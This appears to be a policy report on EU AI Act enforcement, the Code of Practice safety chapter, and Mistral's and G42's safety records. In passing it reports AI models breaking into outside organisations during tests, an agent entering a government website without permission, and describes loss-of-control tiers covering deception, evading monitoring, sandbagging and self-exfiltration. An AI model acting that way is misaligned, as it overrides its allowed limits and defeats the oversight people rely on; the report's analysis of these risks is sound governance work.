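*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes four articles that the AI Office has been able to use against a provider since 2 August 2026. Article 91 allows it to demand documents and information. Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model, with outside experts if necessary, and to demand the access it needs. Article 93 allows it to require changes or safeguards, and to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 101 covers fines.

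The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The 3% limit therefore applies only to companies with a turnover above €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €1 billion would face a fine of at most €30 million, which is 1% of the €3 billion Mistral raised in its latest funding round. Companies can be fined for giving misleading answers as well as for breaking the safety duties.

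A well-funded sovereign developer can tolerate the fine, and a government that pays it for its own research centre may hardly notice. Collecting the fine from a developer with no assets in Europe could also be slow. Losing the European market is a more serious threat, above all to Mistral.

Withdrawal works well for a model that a company runs on its own servers. With an open-weight model, the AI Office could get the official download removed and perhaps persuade sites such as Hugging Face to delete other copies. But its best opportunity to act is before the release, when the provider has notified the Commission and the weights are still private.

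### What the AI Office has done so far

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with the providers of the most advanced models as the AI Office's preferred first tool. The AI Office continued these dialogues after its formal powers began.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents foreign providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The requests also showed that the AI Office expected providers to have checked whether their models fell within the rules and to have appointed a representative.

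More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received the requests, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The Commission did not name the companies, so Mistral or a Gulf developer could have been among them. The Commission's spokesman said most of the questions concerned safety and copyright (AFP, 2026, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*).

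The AI Office has since focused on OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, both companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations during tests. In September, a Commission spokesman warned that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this threat as new in connection with actual incidents.

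Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

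By 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because both happened during testing. The Commission may argue that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. Article 55 gives this argument some support, because it refers to risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use. The Act's research exclusion also does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but that phrase seems to mean planned trials outside a laboratory, so it is hard to apply to a model that escaped from a laboratory.

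The outcome will matter for sovereign developers that have had no such incident. If the lawyers are right, Article 55 might not apply to Mistral until it released something, even if it had already built the world's most capable model and was using it to design the next one. A model used internally like this could be at its most useful to its developer while outsiders know the least about it.

Critics already consider the AI Office too passive. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's break-in from a company blog post, as 高 reports. By October, critics were also faulting the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Four months is a short time to judge a new regulator, and the Office started briskly by questioning more than 30 companies within its first month.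 But it has not yet shown that it will stop a release, and its first targets are American, whereas acting against a favoured European company would be a harder test.

### Reliance on the providers' own definitions

Access to documents may not be enough for the AI Office to judge a model. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the Office has little power over the definitions it uses to enforce the law. Providers largely decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. They can present these decisions as technical even when they involve a choice of values.

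One of Martino Lena's examples is how OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for dangerous abilities. When a model refuses a task in such a test, developers can't tell whether it could have done it. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which assumes the worst about the model. Under this rule, a model that completed 40 of 100 dangerous tasks, refused 30 and failed 30 would score 70%. It would score 40% if refusals counted as failures, and 57% (40 out of 70) if they were left out. If the danger threshold were 60%, the model would exceed it only under OpenAI's rule.

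Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points at which developers make such choices. Developers would have to explain each choice, though they could still decide as they liked. Regulators could then compare companies and notice which ones consistently made unusual choices. This seems a modest and useful reform, but it would mainly improve explanations, because a developer could still choose a lenient rule and explain clearly why.

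The AI Office can also do more already than the criticism suggests. Under Article 92 it can run its own evaluations and decide how to count refusals. Once an open-weight model's weights are public, it can do this without the developer's permission. But it needs enough skilled people, and it has to act before the release for the results to be of much use.

Three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, raised a more basic problem in an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026. According to Uuk's summary, they are concerned that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results.

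Compute is easier to verify than a developer's judgment that a remaining risk is acceptable. The AI Office could ask for the training logs and compare them with the number of chips and the electricity they used. If a developer with 3,800 chips declared 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but its records showed the whole cluster working on the model for 90 days, the estimate used above would give about 2.6 × 10²⁵, and the developer would have to explain the fourfold difference. There is no comparable record for checking that judgment about risk, and since Article 55 sets no limit on acceptable risk, the AI Office would have to defend its own limit in court.

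## The Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it leaves the method largely to them. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice provides a method. A provider that follows it writes a safety framework, tests its model against levels of danger set in advance, and goes ahead only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable. Mistral has signed the Code, but no Gulf developer has.

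Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, which drew more than 1,600 written submissions, according to the European Commission. The Code's other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, concern every provider of a general-purpose model, while the safety chapter concerns only those whose models pose systemic risk. The safety chapter's chairs assumed this would be 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

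### What signing changes

The Code creates no legal duties of its own. A provider that signs and follows it can use it to show compliance with the Act, and the Commission then focuses on checking whether the provider keeps to the Code. However, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), the official text of the chapter, states that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The AI Office could therefore accept that a provider had followed every step and still find a breach of Article 55.

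A provider that declines to sign the Code has to comply with the Act in some other way and tell the AI Office how. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests a gap analysis comparing the provider's measures with those in the Code, so the AI Office can still use the Code as a point of comparison. Providers that don't sign may also face more requests for information and for access to test their models.

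G42 would be in this position if it offered a model with systemic risk in Europe. It could start its gap analysis from its existing framework, but TII and HUMAIN would have no framework to start from unless they have written one since METR's December 2025 count.

A signatory can withdraw at any time, and the AI Office has to invite signatories to sign any updated version. A provider that withdrew would still have to comply with the Act but would lose a convenient way of proving compliance. During the first year, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet carried out every measure as acting in good faith. That leniency ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

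### Who has signed

Kroet (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. The list had grown to 28 by April 2026 but shrunk to 21 by September, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Eight small organisations had left the list and one had joined. The Commission gave no reason for the departures, which included none of the developers discussed here.

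The European signatories in September included Mistral, LINAGORA and Pleias from France; Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs from Germany; Almawave, Domyn and Fastweb from Italy; and Dweve from the Netherlands. G42, TII, HUMAIN and MBZUAI had not signed. Neither had Meta, which had refused publicly, nor the Chinese developers of the strongest open-weight models.

Being on the Commission's list of signatories does not prove that a company accepted the safety chapter. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models*, reported that Aleph Alpha intended to sign only the transparency and copyright chapters because it had moved away from building frontier models. The list notes that xAI signed only the safety chapter, but it mentions no such limit for Aleph Alpha.

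Signing also gives a company some influence. *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the AI Office chairs a task force of signatories, which first met in January 2026 to coordinate guidance and research. Mistral can argue there for an interpretation of the Code that suits open-weight developers, while G42 would have to accept whatever interpretation emerged.

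### Writing the framework

The first commitment is to adopt a "state-of-the-art" safety framework. The provider must have approved it both within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the condition for systemic risk and at least two weeks before release. For example, a provider that learns on 1 March that a planned training run will cross 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the Commission by 15 March. If it waits until that day, it must approve its framework by 12 April, when training may have barely started. Mistral and TII missed the deadline in the Seoul pledge without consequence. Under the Code, the deadline can be determined from training records, and a regulator expects to receive the framework.

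The provider must explain in its framework when it will test its models, what levels of risk it will accept, what safeguards each level requires and who is responsible. It must also forecast when it will build a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far. The forecast can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities. This requirement is useful for a developer that is catching up, because the developer has to consider the next level of risk before reaching it.

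The framework must describe whether governments or other outsiders influence decisions to develop, release or use a model, and by what process. The later report on each model must state whether they influenced those decisions for that model. This requirement is especially relevant to state-backed developers, and none of the other commitments covered so far includes it. Mistral would have to disclose to the AI Office any formal role the French government has in its release decisions, though informal pressure, such as a phone call from a minister, would be harder to capture.

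The provider must give the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of approving it. At least once a year after the model's release, the provider must also assess whether the framework is adequate and whether staff have followed it. The Code allows a self-assessment, which is closer to G42's internal audit than to an outside inspection.

### Identifying the risks

Providers must always examine four risks:

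- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** a model makes it much easier to carry out an attack with such weapons, or makes the attack more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, for example by finding and exploiting weaknesses automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion or deception.

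Providers must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include damage to critical infrastructure and the concentration of power. For each risk they identify, providers write scenarios of how the harm could occur.

G42's framework covers much less.

| Risk | Code of Practice | G42's capability thresholds |
|---|---|---|
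| Biological weapons | Always | Yes |
| Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | Always | No |
| Cyberattacks | Always | Yes |
| Loss of control, including AI that improves AI | Always | No |
| Harmful manipulation | Always | No, a possible future addition |
| Other large-scale risks | If the provider identifies them | No |

The biggest difference is loss of control, which the Code defines to include deception, resistance to changes in a model's goals, and models that create or improve other models.

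Siméon Campos of SaferAI, the non-profit that helped G42 with its framework, called the Code's lists of dangerous abilities and tendencies "pretty state-of-the-art" in a talk, *The EU Code of Practice*. A small developer could use those lists to decide what to test for, even without signing the Code.

### Testing the model and setting tiers

Providers must test each model with methods that are at least state of the art. Testers must bring out the model's full capabilities, using tools, better prompts and further training, and allow for the possibility that it deliberately underperforms. They must bring out at least as much capability as a realistic attacker could. An attacker can retrain an open-weight model or remove its refusals, so a fair test has to include both.

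Under the Code, 20 business days is enough testing time for most risks and methods. The testers need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The provider then combines the results with other evidence, such as past incidents and expert interviews, to estimate how likely and severe each harm is.

The provider uses risk tiers, the Code's version of capability thresholds, to decide from these estimates whether a risk is acceptable. For each of the four specified risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Unlike G42's framework, the Code has the provider leave a safety margin in case the model improves after testing, the tests missed something or people get around the safeguards.

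An example shows how the margin works. Suppose a provider sets a cyber tier at solving half of a set of hacking problems that each take an expert about eight hours. Its new model solves 44 out of 100. Its earlier models improved by about 10 percentage points in the months after release, as users gave them better tools. The provider should therefore expect

44% + 10% = 54%,

which is above the 50% tier. It should treat the model as having reached the tier, even though the test result alone was below it. The provider chose both the tier and the size of the margin in this example, and with a margin of 5 points the same model would have passed.

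### Deciding whether to proceed

Signatories promise to develop, release or use a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. This commitment is close to the central Seoul promise and more explicit than Article 55.

The word "use" could prove important because it includes the provider's own use. A signatory that keeps a dangerous model for its own research has still made a commitment about it. Lawyers disagree with the Commission about how far the Act applies to models before release. But a signatory has accepted in writing that the assessment covers the model's whole life, including development, which should make it harder to argue later that internal use concerned only the company.

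### Safeguards, reports and responsibility

Safeguards must withstand attempts to remove them, given how the provider distributes the model. Examples include filtering dangerous material out of the training data, filtering requests and answers, and keeping the weights private at first. Only filtering the training data still works after an open release.

The provider must also protect the model from theft. Its defences should stop, at a minimum, an outside group comparable to ten experienced hackers who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. They should also stop insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the company. G42's Level 3 sets a higher security target, but none of G42's current thresholds triggers it.

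By the time of release, the provider must send the AI Office a report on the model. In it, the provider explains why the risks are acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. The report includes all relevant test results, with at least five random examples of the model's answers from each test, and describes how the provider expects to develop the model over the next six months. The AI Office may let a provider it trusts send the full report up to 15 business days late, if a shorter one arrives on time. The provider normally updates the report on its most capable models every six months.

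A late report is a more serious problem for an open model than for a closed one, because thousands of people could download the weights in the 15 business days before the AI Office sees the test results. The interim report must still justify the decision to release the model, but it can omit the supporting evidence.

Providers may also remove passages from the report if national security laws require it. This exception is reasonable for an independent company, but a state-backed developer's government could both want the model to succeed and make part of the report secret. The exception does not cover the framework, which the AI Office sees in full.

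The Code separates the people in a company who build models from those who monitor the risks. A provider meets the standard automatically if, among other things, a board committee or independent council oversees risk management and at least one senior executive monitors it without also running research or products. G42's original governance board would probably not have qualified, because it consisted of executives and included the head of the company's model-building subsidiary. The Code allows other arrangements, but the provider would have to justify them.

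### Reporting incidents

The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm, and it runs from when the provider learns that its model was involved, directly or indirectly. A reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report.

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
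| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The provider then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing.

These deadlines are strict for a company that runs its own model, because it may find signs of an attack in its logs within hours. But the deadlines might never start for an open-weight developer such as Mistral, because someone who uses a downloaded model to attack a hospital leaves no record with the developer. The Code sensibly expects providers to look for such cases in police reports, news stories, social media and research papers, but investigators would first have to work out which model the attacker used.

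### Relief for small firms and less capable models

Small, medium-sized and slightly larger companies can give less detail in their model reports, assign oversight to one board member instead of a committee, and ask the AI Office to help arrange outside tests. They still have to set tiers, test their models and hold back any model whose risks are unacceptable. The chapter doesn't state the size limits. After its latest funding round, Mistral seems less likely to benefit than Pleias or Domyn.

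A second kind of relief depends on the model and could matter more. If a model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model on a particular risk, the provider can skip outside testing for that risk. If this is true of every risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly updates and does not have to publish anything about the model.

The reference model must have been on the market before 10 July 2025 or have gone through the Code's full assessment. The provider must know it well, including its architecture and safeguards, and have no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on short tests of general ability and of the specific danger, apart from negligible differences, and must have no other known difference that makes it materially more dangerous.

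This resembles G42's testing shortcut, but the Code is stricter about which models can serve as the comparison. Mistral would usually have to compare a new model with one of its own. It could not just show that the new model scored lower than Claude, because it has no inside knowledge of how Anthropic built Claude or protects it.

Equal ability is not enough if the safeguards differ. A company might serve a capable model from its own computers with strong filters, then want to publish the weights of another model with the same scores. People who downloaded the second model could use it without the filters. That is a known difference in safeguards, so the second model should not qualify.

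Like G42's shortcut, the relief shrinks as a developer's models improve. However, the date in the first condition is generous, because a model released in June 2025 can serve as a reference even if nobody assessed it under the Code, provided that nothing else suggests its risks are unacceptable.

### When outsiders do not have to test the model

Signatories must let qualified independent evaluators test a model before release, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or the signatory cannot find a qualified evaluator. To use the second exception, a signatory must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must also account for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the model's risk, and explain its search to the AI Office.

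The second exception is understandable, since few organisations can test a model for biological weapons risks, but it is easy to abuse. A developer could advertise an unattractive job for four weeks and report that nobody suitable applied. The AI Office could challenge that claim, particularly if a rival had found an evaluator in the same month.

The definition of independence says an evaluator must not depend on the provider financially or take orders from it, but does not mention a shared owner, a gap that matters for sovereign developers. A government laboratory in Abu Dhabi could meet the definition when evaluating TII even if both answered to the same officials. A French public institute testing Mistral would raise a milder version of the same problem.

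After release, the provider must also give independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against them for publishing what they find, and it normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. An open-weight developer can meet much of this duty by publishing the weights. If it also has an unpublished version that does not refuse requests, evaluators should get access to that too.

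### How the security duties treat open weights

The duty to protect a model's weights ends when the provider publishes them, since anyone can then download them. The duty also does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model, because a thief would gain little from stealing it when a better one is available for free.

This second exemption probably covers most European developers today. Mistral Large 4 is well behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, on the general index quoted earlier. But Mistral reports a much higher ranking in cybersecurity, and the Code does not explain how to compare two models when one is more capable overall and the other is more capable in a dangerous area. Under a cautious reading, a model would not qualify for the exemption if it was more capable in any of the four specified risk areas.

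The exemption depends on how capable the best open-weight model is. When a developer releases the weights of a stronger one, every company with a weaker model can relax its security under the Code. A developer that overtakes the best open-weight model loses the exemption and needs defences that take months to build. The Code allows providers to introduce these defences gradually as a model improves, and a developer that expects to lose the exemption would be wise to start early.

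Even with either exemption, a provider may publish the weights only if it finds the risks acceptable, given that people may remove the safeguards. The Code lists recall among the possible responses to unacceptable risk, but recall is useless once people have copied the weights. An open-weight developer therefore needs a larger safety margin than a closed one.

### When a framework must be public

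Signatories promise to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove commercial secrets and anything whose publication would weaken their safeguards. A provider whose models are all about as safe as existing ones does not need to publish a summary of its framework.

The Seoul signatories, by contrast, promised to publish a framework whether or not publication would reduce risk. Mistral could therefore comply with the Code but break its Seoul promise if it sent a framework to the AI Office on time but did not publish it because it judged publication unnecessary. Its absence from METR's list in December 2025 shows only that METR had found no published framework, so Mistral may have had an unpublished one.

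Under this arrangement, the AI Office gets the whole framework and the test results, but the public, foreign governments and rival developers would not know what level of danger Mistral considered acceptable. They also could not tell if Mistral raised that level just before releasing a stronger model. The AI Office could, because every update must come with a list of changes and the reasons for them.

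The condition probably exists because the Code is meant to help providers meet the Act's duties and cannot add new ones, and Article 55 does not require providers to publish a framework. The Commission could argue that publication is nearly always necessary for open-weight models, because people who build products on them need to know which risks the developer tested for. So far, providers make the initial judgment about whether publication is necessary.

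### What a document written for the Code looks like

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet both the Code and a Californian law on frontier AI (OpenAI, 2026). The document has three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It is the public summary of a longer framework, which may contain more.

The loss-of-control tiers show how a company can describe a danger that G42's framework omits. At Tier 1, a model completes complex tasks but does not approach an expert's ability, and it deceives people only when a tester pushes it to. At Tier 2, it roughly matches an expert on long projects and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. At Tier 3, it outperforms the best experts, works alone for long periods, and hides so well that monitoring cannot rule out an escape from human control. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

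The summary also has weak points. It sets out no tier for harmful manipulation, although the Code requires one for each specified risk. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release works better for this risk than testing beforehand. OpenAI also writes that it "may" seek input from outside experts, whereas the Code requires outside testing, with listed exceptions. OpenAI is one of the best-resourced developers and still had these gaps ten months after the Code appeared, so a smaller developer would probably find the same parts difficult.

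OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is its provider in the EU, and the subsidiary's board oversees systemic risk for European purposes. A Gulf developer that wanted to sign the code, such as G42, could set up something similar and give the AI Office a board to deal with. It is unclear, however, whether a subsidiary in Dublin could stop its parent company in Abu Dhabi from releasing a model.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that any developer can copy. It is often more specific than OpenAI's summary:

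| Risk | METR's example of a tier |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Solves, half the time, hacking problems that take a typical expert eight hours |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Makes non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with a weapon that could kill more than 100 people |
| Automated AI research | Completes, half the time, machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or more than doubles researchers' speed |
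| Sabotage | Could undermine security, safety research or monitoring inside the company |
| Harmful manipulation | Left blank for the developer to fill in |

METR also suggests when to test during training, such as each time effective compute doubles. If training methods stayed the same, a model whose training run grew from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP would be tested three times, at 2, 4 and 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer following this schedule would see a dangerous ability emerging well before the model was finished.

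The template would be demanding for an open-weight developer, which could not publish the weights of a model that reached the chemical and biological tier. The cyber tier does not ban publication, but the developer would have to check the identity of anyone using the model's advanced hacking abilities, which it cannot do once people run the model on their own machines. According to METR, the Code does not prescribe these tiers and safeguards, so Mistral could choose others.

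### The burden on companies

Companies have criticized the Code mainly as a burden. Meta argued that it restricts innovation, and the law firm Slaughter and May reported that some industry bodies objected to "burdensome" external risk assessments. Andrews, writing for the privacy association IAPP, described the Code as part of a wider dispute over EU digital rules, which companies have long called too heavy.

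Complying with the chapter is a burden, particularly for a developer that is behind. Twenty business days of testing is about four weeks, nearly a third of the 93-day gap between the best open-weight model and the best closed models. A company also has to pay for skilled testers, computing time and security staff, which take a larger share of a small budget.

But the provider can test for several risks at once and begin before training ends, so testing should usually cause less delay than it seems to. The exceptions for small firms and similarly safe models also remove some of the most expensive duties from the developers least able to afford them. A provider that refuses to sign must still meet the duties in Article 55. The Commission presents the Code as the cheaper way to comply, which is plausible for a company that would otherwise have to invent its own method and persuade a regulator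 to accept it.

The chairs had some sympathy with the complaint and warned that the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years, although they had written the chapter for a handful. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures of capability, or give providers a quick way to contest their status. These changes would suit the rules better to their purpose, but could also exempt a sovereign developer shortly before it caught up with the leading developers.

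### The objection that providers set their own tiers

The Code's main weakness for safety, which it shares with the Seoul commitments, is that each provider decides how much danger is too much. The provider must define a risk tier that its model has not yet reached, but this need not be one at which it would stop. When a model reaches the highest tier, the provider can define a higher one, add some safeguards and continue.

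When METR revised its template in November 2025, it added that it did not believe the document "reduces risks to acceptable levels". This comment was about the template, which METR does not guarantee complies with the Code. But METR built the template mainly from the Code's requirements, so a developer could evidently follow the structure of those requirements closely and still write a framework it considers inadequate.

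The Code's defenders argue, with some justification, that fixed limits would have been hard to write for abilities that researchers are still learning to measure, and could have been out of date within a year. Providers also have to justify their tiers to a regulator that can see the evidence and compare tiers across companies. A provider that set an absurdly high tier would struggle to call its framework state-of-the-art. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter went "far beyond current industry practices" and could meaningfully improve safety if enough companies adopted it.

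This answer depends on the AI Office having people who can tell whether a tier is reasonable or just convenient for the developer. The chairs were also worried about this, and wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, with higher pay and faster recruitment. They also asked for a separate team to follow developments at the frontier and a channel for employees to report problems anonymously.

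## Mistral's safety record and the release of Mistral Large 4

Mistral is the only developer covered here that has signed the Seoul commitments, the Code of Practice and the Paris Call. Yet it has published very little about which dangerous abilities it tests for, or what would make it withhold a model. This lack of detail became more important in October 2026, when Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4, a model with strong cybersecurity skills. The main safety result it announced was how often the model refuses malicious requests, but anyone who downloads the weights can remove those refusals.

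### What Mistral has published

METR's December 2025 list of safety frameworks included none from Mistral, and the company does not appear to have published one since. Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve frameworks that other companies had written, so Mistral has no grade to compare with G42's.

Mistral does publish other documents, including a governance page that lists the versions of each model with their release dates, classification and documentation. In June 2026 the page listed Mistral Large 3, from December 2025, as a "General Purpose AI Model" and did not mention systemic risk. This suggests that Mistral put the model in the AI Act's lower tier, but the label is not conclusive, because a model with systemic risk is also a general-purpose model. On the model's download page, Mistral describes its architecture, languages and hardware needs, and gives its licence as Apache 2.0,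 which lets people use and change the model for any purpose.

Mistral has also released safety tools for its customers. The newest is Shieldstral, an open-weight model from August 2026 that checks text and images. A company writes its own rule as a question, such as "Does this message ask for help breaking into a computer?", and the tool returns a safety score and a yes or no, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mistral introduces Shieldstral to provide lightweight policy-aware moderation for AI models* (2026). This is useful to a bank that runs Mistral's models on its own machines and wants to control what its staff do with them, but an attacker would run the models without it.

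Europe Alternatives' *Mistral AI*, a directory entry and therefore a fairly weak source, lists two standard security certificates, SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001. These cover how well Mistral protects data and systems, and a company with dangerous models could hold both.

### Stanford's transparency index

Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models publishes the most detailed outside record of what Mistral discloses. Its researchers score developers on 100 indicators. For each one, they check the developer's public documents against a written standard and award one point or none. In the December 2025 edition of the record, they assessed Mistral Medium 3, a closed model from May 2025.

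On the first 68 indicators, which run from training data to usage, Mistral earned six points, according to Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*. It earned them for listing the tools it offers for building agents, publishing ability tests, describing protection against theft, keeping a change log, announcing future models and publishing terms of use. The scores that bear most directly on risk were these:

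| What the researchers looked for | Points |
|---|---|
| A list of the risks considered during development | 0 |
| Results of tests for those risks | 0 |
| Names of outside evaluators who tested the model before release | 0 |
| Numbers and kinds of contractors who assessed risks | 0 |
| A list of safeguards added in training | 0 |
| Evidence that the safeguards worked | 0 |
| Measures against theft of the weights | 1 |
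| Thresholds at which a risk would delay or block a release | 0 |

Mistral received these zeros because it disclosed nothing, and it may still have taken the measures in question. The researchers also give a point to a developer that says it does nothing, so Mistral could have earned the last point in the table by stating that it used no risk thresholds, and the third by stating that no outsider had tested the model. The scores therefore don't show whether Mistral had thresholds and kept them private or had none, and neither case helps someone trying to check the Seoul promise.

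The researchers also found no scheme that gives outside researchers free use of the model. Mistral did offer free credits to "Ambassadors", but it chose them partly for "a genuine passion for Mistral AI", so they are not the people best placed to look for the model's faults.

The index is a limited guide to Mistral today because it covers a single model, released before the AI Act's duties began, and counts only public disclosures. A report sent only to the AI Office would score no points. Mistral Large 4 would score higher on some indicators, since Mistral has published the model's weights, its size and the number of chips used to train it. However, the one point in the table would mean much less for Mistral Large 4, because its weights are free to download and nobody needs to steal them.

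### Mistral's public positions

Mistral has argued for years that the law should focus on products rather than the models inside them. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, made that case publicly in November 2023, during the final negotiations over the AI Act. France, Germany and Italy took a similar position and proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for developers of general-purpose models, but legislators kept binding rules. In July 2025 Mensch joined other European executives in an open letter asking for a two-year pause in the Act, and Mistral signed the Code of Practice the same month. The two steps are compatible, because a company can want a law postponed and still choose the least burdensome way to comply with it.

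Mensch took up the same theme on 29 September 2026, when he told CNBC that the American debate over AI safety had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". Mistral has no plans to slow down. *A cover for the negligence* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mensch also argued that companies need systems to contain AI agents, because an agent with many tools can do things nobody expects. He added that Mistral gives its business customers ways to monitor their agents.

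Plenty of evidence supported the charge. Anthropic had described three tests in which its models reached the internet and got into real organisations' systems, and an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website without permission the same month. Better containment might have prevented all of these incidents, and Mensch was right that talk about distant dangers is no substitute for it.

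But the public knows about Anthropic's three cases because Anthropic described them. Mistral may have had fewer incidents, or less capable agents, or it may have disclosed less, and outsiders can't easily tell which from its record. The day before the interview, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet OpenAI's safety standards. The Seoul signatories promised to make this kind of decision, but Mistral has published no standard for when it would do so.

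Containment also fits Mistral's own business only partly, because Mistral cannot monitor agents that run on downloaded weights.

In the same interview, Mensch called the American lead "not extremely large" and said he expected Mistral's next model to close the gap "very significantly". Mistral has marketed its models as "frontier-class" since at least Mistral Medium 3. These claims weaken the excuse, discussed earlier in the case of TII, that a developer behind the frontier has nothing for a framework to cover.

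### The moderated preview

Mistral opened a public preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026. Anyone could use the model through Mistral's servers, with the company's usual moderation, and Mistral promised to release the weights by the end of the month. Until then, cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and "state authorities" tested the same model with reduced moderation and expanded cyber abilities.

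This order was sensible because Mistral could still fix a problem or cancel the release. A version with reduced moderation is also closer to what an attacker would end up using.

The timetable was less reassuring, because Mistral announced the release date for the weights before the testers had finished. It evidently did not expect them to find anything that would stop the release. Mistral could still have delayed, as OpenAI's cancellation shows, but a delay is more embarrassing once the date is public.

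The model also changed during the tests, because Mistral continued to train it with reinforcement learning for three weeks. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether a model can complete programming work by typing commands, rose from 28% to 41%. Mistral wrote that the gains were accelerating "with no signs of saturation". Anyone who tested the model in the first week therefore tested a noticeably weaker version.

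Even if the outside testers began on the first day of the preview and received every new version, they had 17 business days before Mistral released the weights on 29 October. The Code of Practice treats 20 as enough for most risks. The shortfall is small, and some partners may have started earlier, but nobody can have spent 20 business days on the final version unless Mistral finished training it well before the release.

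Mistral did not name the state authorities, which could have included French security agencies looking for dangers, ministries deciding whether to buy the model, or both. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that Mistral described the early testers only as governments and enterprises. She mentions only one request from them, for more control over how long the model thinks before it answers, which is a customer's concern and not a safety finding.

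### What the cyber scores measure

Mistral's best-known cyber results belong to the preview and not to the weights that people can download.

| Test | What the model has to do | Preview | Released weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym-E2E | Reproduce and patch real flaws in open-source software | 82% | 79% |
| Cybench | Solve 40 exercises from security competitions | 93% | – |
| Artificial Analysis Cyber Index | Find, reproduce and patch flaws, across several tests | Top five worldwide | 51% |

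The two CyberGym-E2E scores may not be comparable, so the small fall does not necessarily mean that the model got worse. *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (LeMagIT, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis revised its tests between the two scores. LeMagIT also judged that the revised tests supported Mistral's claims about cybersecurity but showed gaps in the model's programming ability.

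CyberGym-E2E tests models on memory-safety bugs in C and C++ programs, which let a program read or write memory it should not touch. The model has to produce an input that triggers the bug, which proves that the flaw is real, and then change the code so that the input no longer does harm and the program still works.

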